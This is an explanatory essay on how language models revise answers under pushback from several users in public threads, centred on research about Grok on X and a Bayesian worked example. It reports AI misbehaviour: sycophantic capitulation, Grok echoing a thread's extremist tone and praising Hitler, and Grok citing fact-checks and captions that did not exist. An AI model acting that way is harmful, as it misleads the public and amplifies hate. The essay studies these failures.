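# How AI models should revise their answers when many users push back at once

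## What it means for a model to change its answer in a public thread

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Most people use them in private chats, but some models now also answer in public. On X, for example, people tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that they mostly do this inside conversations already under way. The model's reply then appears in a thread, a public conversation in which many people, and sometimes a model, reply to one another. Anyone in the thread can post a correction, meaning a reply that calls the model's answer wrong, whether or not the correction is right or comes with a reason. Several people may do so at once, and they may disagree about the right answer.

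When users push back in a public thread, the model can keep its answer, replace it, or call the question open. Belief revision means changing an answer, or the confidence in it, after new input. The hard part in a thread is distinguishing replies that bear on the question from those that only apply pressure.

### What the model has to go on

A model receives only the text (and perhaps the images) that the surrounding software passes on from a thread. Its reply depends on that input and on its weights, which are numbers set during training that conversations don't change. If the software passes on only the post that tags the model, the other replies don't affect its answer. If the software passes on a link without the linked page's contents, the model can take into account little more than the fact that someone gave a link.

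Most models learned from conversations between one user and one assistant, and the usual interfaces have a single slot for the user's words. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software joins several people's messages into one block of user text, with a name in front of each. The model then has to rely on those names to tell whether one person has changed their mind or two people disagree. Yang and colleagues studied conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive halting a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and found that models followed instructions much less reliably when users were in conflict. They argue that a model without an explicit rule for such conflicts may favour assertive wording or whoever speaks most often. Factual disputes reach the model in the same format, and this would be a poor way to settle them.

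A model's "belief" can mean just the answer it gives and the probability it puts on that answer, with no claim about inner experience. Even this limited sense needs some support, because a model might state one probability when asked and act on a different one. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about every case in three sets of 500. The sets covered whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment came out. They then checked whether one number per case, inferred from some of the responses, would predict the rest. For the most capable models it predicted them well, and the probability a model gave when asked directly had over 90% of the inferred number's predictive power. Weak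 models' responses were much less consistent with one another.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A researcher can ask a model for its credence in an answer, or ask the model the same question a hundred times and count how often it gives that answer. If it does so 60 times, the estimate is 0.6. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the assumption behind the counting method, that the frequency of an answer matches the model's credence in it. Nobody can check this assumption by reading the credence off the model's weights.

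Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model (the weights) from an instance of it (the weights together with a particular text). They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning the instance had just written. So if two users tag the same model in the same thread, the two instances may have different credences before either receives an objection.

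### Giving in and digging in

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful revision, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The model correctly answers that Brendan Canty is a musician, then switches to poet when the user doubts it without saying why. The paper also gives an example of a beneficial revision, in which a wrong answer becomes a right one. The model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then switches to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Bruch's concerto.

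A model can revise its answer sensibly and still be wrong, because even an excellent source is sometimes mistaken, and it can end up right by trusting a wild guess. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore judges a revision by the support available at the time, since the model doesn't know the correct answer. A model can fail that standard through capitulation, which is giving up a well-supported answer without good reason, or through stubbornness, which is keeping an answer that the available evidence has overturned.

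Sycophancy is agreeing with a user beyond what the evidence supports. Agreement is not harmful in itself, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophancy only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. The paper also treats strongly challenging a valid claim as a mistake. Conformity is moving towards an answer because a group gives it. A model that sides with five strangers against the user who asked the question may be conforming, but it is not being sycophantic towards that user.

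Training models to stand firm may also teach them to resist sensible correction, because it looks the same as capitulation from the outside. In both cases, someone objects and the answer changes. Shapira and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. When a user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. The lower rate alone doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer, because it also resisted suggestions from sources that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. It adopted those 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted them 98% of the time. In half of these questions, the model was initially wrong and the suggestion was right. Even if all of Opus 5's changes were in that half, it rejected nearly half of the correct suggestions.

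Making a model more resistant to pressure can also make it less willing to accept good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it accepted genuine evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. In two small models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, chosen only because they supported sycophantic answers. The models then yielded to users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including correct ones. Their general abilities changed little. The tendency to give in to users seems to partly share a mechanism with the ability to learn from reliable sources such as textbooks.

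Training a model only to accept evidence can also make it more likely to give in to pressure. When Ma and colleagues trained the same Llama model this way, it accepted evidence 15 points more often on a set of mathematical problems, but it also gave in to pressure without evidence about 12 points more often.

I would be wrong to call this a law, however, and the evidence does not support one.

On questions about little-known people and things, Ma and colleagues' training against pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and also made models more responsive to evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that room to reason matters too, in tests of small open models on multiple-choice questions. Lee answered every reply with the same empty challenge, a statement of doubt and "Are you sure?". Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, k the share of right answers it then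 abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − ak, so it raises accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k).

With up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) for its reply, Qwen3-4B answered 66% of questions correctly before it was challenged (a). After the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (k) and repaired 43.2% of its wrong ones (c). At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy if the model starts below about 76%, and this one raised it by 5.7 points although it contained no information. With 96 tokens, the model repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve. Lee also tried to suppress caving by adjusting the model's internal state while it answered without reasoning. This cut abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repaired wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Posts in a thread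 tend to be short, so challenges may not improve public replies unless the model reasons at length before it posts.

### Other people as evidence and as pressure

Psychologists faced a similar problem when studying people. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that their colleagues used "group influence" for quite different things. Informational influence leads a person to accept what someone else says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations, for instance to fit in or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone may voice a view they privately reject, or learn from an opponent they have no wish to please. Someone may also revise their estimate of a line's length after using a measuring instrument they trust, without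 seeking anyone's approval.

Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students the easy task of matching a line with one of three others, after hearing or seeing the judgments of three supposed fellow subjects. On 24 of 36 trials, those judgments were unanimous and wrong. Students who sat face to face with the others gave the same wrong answer 7.08 times on average, and students who pressed buttons behind partitions did so 5.92 times. When Deutsch and Gerard told students behind partitions that they belonged to a group, and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average more than doubled, to 12.47.

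People who judge such lines alone make almost no mistakes, so the 5.92 errors behind partitions suggest that students also took the others' answers as evidence. Social pressure may still explain some of those errors, because some students had not realised that they were anonymous. Students who first wrote down and signed their own judgment made only 1.38 errors behind partitions and 2.52 face to face. Signing reduced errors because their first judgments were mostly right. It would presumably make people just as likely to keep a wrong first judgment, and posting an answer could have the same effect on a model.

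We can test whether a model is subject to something like normative influence, without asking whether it wants approval, by checking whether its answers shift with features that bear on acceptance and not on truth. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models each took part in a meeting to choose between displaying an apple and a banana. Each model was given a preference for one fruit and heard colleagues favour the other. Four of the six sided with the colleagues more often when the ballot carried names than when it was anonymous, and five did so more often when the vote would affect a later evaluation, although neither condition gave them any information about the fruit.

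On factual questions, however, Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim had about the same effect whether models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. An audience may matter mainly on questions that facts can't settle, but the two experiments used different models, so comparing them cannot establish this.

### What a thread adds to a private chat

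In a public thread, unlike a private chat, a model responds to several people, and it cannot agree with them all when they contradict each other. Sycophancy then doesn't clearly favor any one answer, so the model's answer may depend on something else, such as the number, tone or order of the replies.

The number of matching replies can mislead when people copy one another. Three matching replies may come from three people who each checked, from one who checked and two who read that person's post, or from three who checked nothing. It matters whether the replies are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one person's reply does not depend on another's or on a source they share. How much each reply should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reply is if one answer is true than if a rival is. Deutsch and Gerard had a similar worry about people,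 and wrote that unless members voice independent judgments, "group consensus is likely to be an empty achievement". Coordination makes the problem worse, because one person can run several accounts, or a group can agree elsewhere on what to post, and the text that reaches the model may look exactly like spontaneous agreement.

The people who reply in a thread also don't represent everyone who reads it. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 of them commented, posting 5,819 comments in all. Among these commenters, people who felt further from the group's views wrote more, as did those who saw the group as polarised. Dating a photograph is a narrower matter than politics, but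 the same caution applies, because readers who find the model's answer convincing and say nothing leave no trace in the thread.

An audience changes why people reply. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) points out that people on social platforms manage how they appear to others, which encourages them to argue as a performance, and that likes and replies give them feedback that private chats lack. A scornful correction may therefore be aimed more at onlookers than at the model. Insistence, anger and repetition put social pressure on the model to agree, but they have no bearing on whether its answer is true.

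Everyone in a public thread reads the same answer, so a model can't tailor its reply to what each person has shown it, as it could in private chats. One post has to serve the person who brought evidence, the person who brought none, and a reader who arrives the next day and sees both the original answer and the revised one.

### The flooded station

This invented example combines these difficulties. Someone posts a photograph of a flooded station in a thread, and a user asks a model when it was taken. The model says 2019, to which it assigns a probability of 0.6. It assigns 0.2 each to 2021 and this week. Six people, P1 to P6, then reply.

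| Person | Date the reply favours | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | This week | The claim, without a reason |
| P2 | This week | A repetition of P1's claim |
| P3 | This week | A repetition of P1's claim |
| P4 | 2021 | A claim to have been there in 2021 |
| P5 | 2019 | A link to an archived 2019 page that shows the photograph |
| P6 | None | An insult to the model |

Three participants say this week, one says 2021 and one says 2019. Readers can't tell from the thread whether P2 and P3 looked at anything besides P1's post, or whether P4 really was at the station. Only P5 offers something that other readers can open and inspect.

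## Grok replying to disputing users on X

Most evidence about how a model handles disputes in public threads comes from Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. People on X have been able to tag it in their posts since March 2025. Readers can also press a button on each post to ask Grok for an explanation, but that opens in a chat window on their own screen, not in the thread.

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that between August and November 2025, about 21,000 posts mentioned Grok in a typical hour, and Grok replied to about 62% of them. The median delay before a reply was 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, according to *Asking Grok*, and 59 seconds for requests to verify a post in early 2026, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Wack and Warren note that by October 2026, X was limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand.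 An objection from someone without a subscription may therefore go unanswered, however good it is.

### What Grok can see

Many people tag Grok with only "is this true?" and it answers about the post above, so it must receive more than the post that tags it. It can also search the web and use other material from X, including Community Notes. Volunteers write these short corrections, and X shows them under a post once contributors who have rated past notes differently find them helpful.

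Grok can also use other people's posts as sources. In one thread that Migliarini and colleagues collected, a user asked how easily a criminal in Ontario could get an illegal gun, and Grok based part of its answer on X users' comments about enforcement. A popular claim could therefore influence Grok even if nobody making it had replied to Grok.

This leaves open whether Grok reads a whole thread. Replies on X form a tree, in which each reply answers one post above it. Suppose six people reply separately to the same Grok answer, and one of those replies triggers a new answer. Grok might receive all six objections, or only that reply and the posts above it. In the second case, it would treat each objection as a separate conversation with one person.

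xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reproduces the template behind the explanation button, which supplies the address of a single post and asks for truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". The instructions for public replies may be different.

### What users want from it in a dispute

Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language interactions to find out what roles users give Grok. Two of the researchers read 1,002 of these interactions in their full threads and identified ten roles. A Gemini model then assigned one role to every interaction, and its labels matched human labels fairly well on a test sample (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

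Grok's most common role was Oracle, in which it simply answered a question, at 34.6% of interactions. Three roles that involve contested claims made up another 42.8%. Grok was an Advocate in 19.4% of interactions, where a user called on it to support their side. It was an Adversary in 12.2%, where it disagreed with a user or had sided with someone else in the thread, and a Truth Arbiter in 11.2%, where it had to determine whether a disputed claim was true. About half of all interactions took place deep in a thread, where fact-checking and debate were more common than at the top.

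Users who want Grok to take their side often put the answer they want into the question. Mei and colleagues saw many requests that began with phrases like "isn't it the case that", and some with a link for Grok to review. Other users quoted an old Grok post that supported them instead of asking again. One user kept asking for names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, to make a point to onlookers. In a thread from Migliarini and colleagues, two users who disagreed about whether the Quran or Hindu scripture was more scientific both tagged Grok against the other. Grok gave the Quran a slight edge, and the user on that side then asked for its "honest opinion" of a picture of a Hindu ritual.

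Users often pressure Grok before it has given any answer, and the answers that people repeat in an argument are a biased selection of those it gives. This can affect onlookers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that reading a chatbot's fact-check changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines.

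Some users may also prefer to correct others through Grok because it spares them abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made through Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the corrections through Grok had. But people chose when to call Grok, so the two sets of disputes may have differed in other ways. Grok itself gets plenty of abuse. Mei and colleagues classed 78% of the interactions in which users criticised its behaviour as debates with Grok as well.

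However, long arguments with Grok seem to be a minority use. Of the 169,137 prompts in *Asking Grok*, 17.8% were requests to verify something and 12.5% were debates. Debates made up 18.6% of prompts from users who appeared in the sample more than once, against 10.3% from users who appeared once, but 76.8% of users appeared only once. That figure overstates the share of people who used Grok only once, since a random sample misses most of each user's prompts.

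The typical dispute is also small. Mei and colleagues checked on a set of Grok replies after 48 hours. More than half had received no reply, and half had 20 views or fewer. In the 182,707 threads that Migliarini and colleagues studied, the most common length was three posts, although some had about 4,000. In most threads, participants hardly interacted beyond a single line of replies. Groups in which people who talked to the same person also talked to each other mostly had fewer than 20 members.

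Even these threads probably draw more engagement than usual. Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes in that collection, but only 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. It is therefore unusual for many users on X to correct Grok at once, but when they do, it tends to be under posts that millions of people see.

### How good the first answer is

How firmly Grok should hold an answer depends partly on how often its first answers are right. Renault and colleagues studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Human fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts users had asked about. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

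A revised version of the paper from September 2026, which Wack and Warren summarise, counts 1,555,275 requests and uses a larger sample of 188 rated posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance, so on this measure Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. But if trained fact-checkers often disagree about a post, some of these questions have no clear answer, and a user who objects to Grok's verdict may have a reasonable case.

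Grok and Perplexity also often disagreed with each other. In the earlier version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and for 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. When the researchers ran versions of Grok outside X, through xAI's programming interface, these agreed with fact-checkers more than the public bot did, and their level of agreement did not differ significantly from that among the fact-checkers. This suggests that a chatbot's answers depend on how the company sets up the model for a platform as well as on the model itself.

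Grok's answers also give users little help in checking them. Wack and Warren sampled 10% of requests to verify posts in January and February 2026, a total of 47,899. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. A user who doubts a vaguely sourced answer can't easily say which part is wrong, and may have little to offer except disagreement.

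### Holding and changing an answer

Mei and colleagues report seeing "little sycophantic behavior" from Grok. It often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts" and explained the facts again. In some cases it apologised and changed its view, for example after concluding that it had relied on a biased source.

This is a useful first impression from people who read many threads, but the paper gives no rate, and the researchers did not work out who was right in each dispute. We therefore can't tell from these observations whether Grok was right to keep or change its answers when it did.

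Two threads from Migliarini and colleagues show how the details of an exchange matter. In the first, Grok named two judges who had refused to unseal documents about Jeffrey Epstein. It added that a Florida judge had also refused a request, but that the specifics varied by source. The user replied with the Florida judge's name, the president who had appointed her, and a link. Grok thanked the user and wrote that multiple sources confirmed this. The correction was easy to accept because it added missing details without contradicting the answer.

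In the second thread, a user asked for the probability that a murdered activist's wife had been involved in his killing. Grok answered 0%. When the user asked whether it was lying, Grok kept its estimate and cited news reports and official investigations. The user then objected that most murderers know their victims, so 0% couldn't be right. Grok accepted the statistic but didn't change its estimate.

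Grok was right not to change its answer in response to the accusation of lying, which contained no evidence. The statistic deserved slightly more weight because, although it is weak evidence about a case in which investigators had already identified a lone suspect, it is a fair objection to a probability of exactly zero. Grok had also promised to update if new facts emerged, but in probability theory no ordinary evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Grok should have started with a small number instead.

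Hostile users sometimes changed Grok's tone without changing its answer. Migliarini and colleagues screened Grok's replies for toxic language with an automatic classifier, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Three annotators then read the flagged replies. Some followed a request to play a character, and others copied an aggressive user's language. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok swore back and explained what heat does to muscle proteins. Anyone measuring how far Grok gives in to users would need to separate tone from substance, because a reply can adopt a user's manner and still reject the user's claim.

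### The missing measurement

No field study appears to have measured how often Grok changes a right or a wrong answer after several users object. Researchers would need threads in which Grok answered a question whose correct answer is known, several people objected, and Grok replied again. They would also need to record what argument or evidence, if any, each objector offered.

| Study | Period of the posts | Sample | What it records of Grok's answers |
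|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking Grok* | March to May 2025 | 169,137 prompts with replies | One reply to each prompt; accuracy not assessed |
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | 1,671,841 requests (earlier version) | Verdicts on posts, with a small sample compared with fact-checkers |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to October 2025 | 182,707 threads | Successive replies in a thread, but no count of changed answers |
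| Mei and colleagues | August to November 2025 | 41,735 interactions | One reply to each prompt, plus observations from full threads |
| Wack and Warren | January to February 2026 | 47,899 requests | Usually the first true-or-false verdict on each post |

The threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected come closest to what such a study would need. Their instructions for labelling discussions include "sycophantic" as a possible stance for Grok, but they report no results for it. Because the researchers started from Grok's replies and worked upwards through the posts that led to them, the collection can also miss objections that Grok never answered, and this gap would be hard to fill.

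Deleted posts could bias the record further. After 48 hours, Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve about 15% of the Grok replies in their sample. Spot checks suggested that most of the deleted ones had disappeared along with the user's post. If people are more likely to delete a question when they dislike the answer, disputed answers disappear more often than welcome ones.

Two newer projects address related questions, but neither measures how often Grok revises its answers under pressure. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them, partly to learn how publication affects the answers. This can show whether a model takes up new evidence, but a single reporter asks each question in neutral words and doesn't dispute the answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in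 the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies, up to August 2026, that mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh. Some of the replies were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers.

The best evidence so far on how Grok responds when many users dispute its answers comes from individual incidents. Reporters chose these incidents because something went wrong, so they show several ways Grok can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

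### The airport video, June 2025

In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, someone posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and said it was Tel Aviv's. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined the dispute in the replies. The uploader insisted that the video was real, dared others to check with Grok, and tagged Grok too. Grok called the video "likely fabricated", but users kept asking. They tagged it 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

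Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that strikes had damaged Tel Aviv's airport and others confirmed it. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage. Several replies said the video showed Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also cited captions that did not appear in it, though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Most of these contradictions arose because different people had started separate exchanges with separate instances of the model, so they were not belief revision. They still affect a dispute, since anyone can keep asking until Grok gives the answer they want. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming the video, a person who asked five times would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.69⁵) of getting at least one confirmation to post as proof.

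The earliest screenshot of the Community Note dates from 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note a minute later, and cited it 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic. Its replies became more accurate, although some still treated the video as real. Here Grok gave more weight to a correction that other contributors had reviewed than to the uploader's insistence, and this worked because the note was right.

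DFRLab also describes a fake video of collapsing buildings that Grok judged to be real based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they were about the strikes in general. Journalists would have written them whether or not this video was fake, so they provided almost no evidence on the users' question of whether it was real.

Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently answered that it could not verify the claim. So it could leave a question open while many people asked about it, at least when it had no footage to interpret.

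### The antisemitic replies, July 2025

The July incident began when an account posted gleefully about children who had died in floods in Texas, and users tagged Grok to get its reaction. Grok linked the hatred in the post to the account's Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with such people, it named Adolf Hitler. Hagen, Jingnan and Nguyen reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in other replies. xAI deleted posts and temporarily restricted the bot.

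The users supplied a tone and a leading question, but hardly any evidence to weigh. A surname is no reason to believe anything about a person's politics, and an anonymous account may not belong to someone with that name.

xAI published an explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software around the model, and not the model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI picked out three instructions as the main causes. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts in the thread ahead of responding responsibly, so that it reinforced hate speech already there.

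xAI was explaining its own failure and gave no figures, but its account is plausible because it said it had tested which lines of the instructions produced the behaviour. If the account is correct, Grok conformed to the thread because of its instructions, without any user having to persuade it. The update may also explain some of the tone copying that Migliarini and colleagues found, but it can't be the only cause, because it lasted 16 hours and the posts they studied cover seven months.

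### The Boston protest footage, October 2025

In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC showed an aerial view of a "No Kings" protest in Boston against the Trump administration. Some users claimed that the footage showed the Women's March of January 2017. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025), published by the debunking site ThatsNonsense, reports that thousands of people asked Grok, which told them that the footage was from 2017. Politicians and influencers, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then accused MSNBC of lying. Cruz later deleted his post.

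The footage was new, and people could have checked this. A reverse image search found no copy from before October 2025, and the trees in film of the 2017 march had visibly different foliage. Grok relied on "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and on a proposed Community Note. The note had not passed the ratings that X requires before displaying one, and it contained no evidence about the date. Columbia Journalism Review later reported that an AI program had written the No Kings notes.

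The note, Grok's answer and the senator's post all said 2017. Grok had relied on the note, and politicians had relied on Grok, so the later claims added almost no evidence to the first, though a reader could have counted three separate sources. In the flooded station example, P2 and P3 also repeat P1's claim, but there a reader can see the repetition. This kind of repetition could become more common as software writes more of the notes. The news site Indicator found that automated writers' share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026.

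Two days after its first wrong answers, Grok was giving the correct year. The program that had written the notes also corrected itself and posted a screenshot of its mistake. Grok may have changed its answer because of new reporting, changes to the notes, or users' objections. We would need a record of what Grok received each time to distinguish between these causes. The revision was beneficial in any case, but it came after the accusation had spread well beyond the people who first asked.

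### The state-dinner photograph, September 2026

On 24 September 2026, President Trump hosted a White House dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. By the next morning, people on X were sharing a photograph in which Elon Musk seemed to be balancing silverware on his finger during Trump's toast. The image was fake, but it was not ridiculous to believe it. As Novak (2026) pointed out in the Gizmodo article *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, footage of Musk doing something similar had gone viral the year before.

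Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of Elon Musk at a state dinner authentic. It defended details such as Musk's appearance and the utensils in his hand while users mocked it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Gizmodo compared the image with an original photograph from Getty. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the altered image, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that it had too little evidence to decide.

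Whether it was unreasonable for Grok to repeat its answer depends on what it had received by then. If a user had posted the Getty original and Grok could open it, calling the altered version authentic again would have been indefensible. The other chatbots' answers suggest that Grok had made an avoidable mistake before anyone objected. If so, part of the remedy is to re-examine the image, however good or bad the objections are.

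In June 2025, readers could at least see that something was wrong because Grok contradicted itself. They had no such sign when it gave a run of matching replies about the dinner photograph. Those replies all came from the same bot and probably relied on the same reading of the picture, so getting the same verdict from Grok ten times did not amount to ten independent checks.

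## What six conflicting replies are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard way to change a credence when new evidence arrives, gives exactly how far a set of replies should move a model, given a few probabilities. For each possible answer, one multiplies the credence it had before the reply by the probability of getting that reply if the answer is true. One then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new credences add up to 1.

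In the flooded station thread, the model initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to 2019 and 0.2 each to 2021 and this week. Suppose that anyone who names a date names the true one with probability 0.6 and each false one with probability 0.2. A reply naming a particular date is then three times as likely if that date is true as if another one is, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the general formula. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over m − 1 wrong answers, the ratio is (m − 1)r/(1 − r), which here is 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3.

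### Working through the thread

P1 says "this week". The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for 2019, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for 2021 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for this week. They add up to 0.28, so the credence in 2019 falls from 0.60 to 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43, the same as the credence in this week. One bare claim from a stranger is enough to remove 2019's lead because that lead was only 3 to 1.

P4 says 2021. Multiplying again gives 0.024 for every date, so each now has a credence of one third. The order of the replies doesn't affect the result. P1 and P4 contradict each other, so at most one of them can be right, but both replies count against 2019 because each was less likely if the photograph dates from that year. Neither reply supports the other's date. If the thread ended here, the model should say that the question is open.

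P2 and P3 add evidence only if they didn't copy their date from P1. If they reached it independently, each multiplies the odds for this week by 3 again, and 2019 falls to 0.09.

Suppose P5's link to an archived page is 50 times more likely if 2019 is right than if either rival date is. The link then brings the probability of 2019 back up to 0.96 if P2 and P3 copied, and to 0.83 if they didn't. P6's insult doesn't change these probabilities, as long as people insult the model equally often whatever the true date is.

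| Replies counted | 2019 | 2021 | This week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| P1 and P4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| P1 to P4, with P2 and P3 as copies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| P1 to P4, all independent | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| All six, with P2 and P3 as copies | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All six, all independent | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

### Which of the inputs matter

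All of these inputs are fictional, like the thread. The next table shows the resulting credence in 2019 when one input changes at a time.

| Inputs | P1 to P4, copies | P1 to P4, independent | All six, copies | All six, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Model starts at 0.8 for 2019 and 0.1 for each rival | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Repliers name the true date with probability 0.4 and each false one with 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
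| Archived page has a ratio of 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Nearly everything affects the result before P5 replies, but afterwards it depends mostly on the archived page. With a ratio of 50, 2019 leads in every row where that ratio applies, whether or not anyone copied. With a ratio of 5, the leading answer depends on whether anyone copied, and "this week" leads with 0.60 if P2 and P3 are independent.

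A ratio of 50 is reasonable if the model can open the page. A photograph archived in 2019 can't show a flood from this week, but the page could be forged, the capture date could be wrong, or the archived picture could be a similar one of another flood. If the software gives the model only the address, a ratio of 5 may be too high. The page also shows only that the photograph existed by 2019. If the model had also considered 2016, the page would have supported that date just as much, so the result also depends on which dates the model considers.

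Repliers may also make some errors more often than others, and a reply is stronger evidence when people rarely give it by mistake. During a flood, people often mistake old pictures for new ones. Suppose that when a picture is from 2019, repliers wrongly date it to this week with probability 0.35 and to 2021 with probability 0.05. If they name the true date with probability 0.6, whatever it is, P1's reply favours this week over 2019 by only 1.7 to 1, while P4's favours 2021 over 2019 by 12 to 1.

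Bayes' rule also gives the model's earlier credence its full weight, which real models may not do. In arithmetic tests of nine models, Kawada and Kellis found that all gave their earlier leanings a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, where 1 is correct. At a weight of 0.4, the 3-to-1 odds favoring 2019 over each rival answer would shrink to about 1.6 to 1 before the model took the reply into account.

### Followers and copies

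In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks when a novice may side with the larger of two groups of experts. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Bayes' rule shows why counting the followers would be a mistake. The likelihood ratio for two matching claims is the ratio for the first claim times a second factor. This factor is the probability that the second person agrees if the first is right, divided by the probability that they agree if the first is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

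The factor is also 1 for someone who repeats the guru only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". P2 can therefore still add evidence after reading P1's post, if P2 would have been less likely to repeat a false claim. This would be true if P2 had also looked for the photograph elsewhere, or had looked for faults in P1's reasons.

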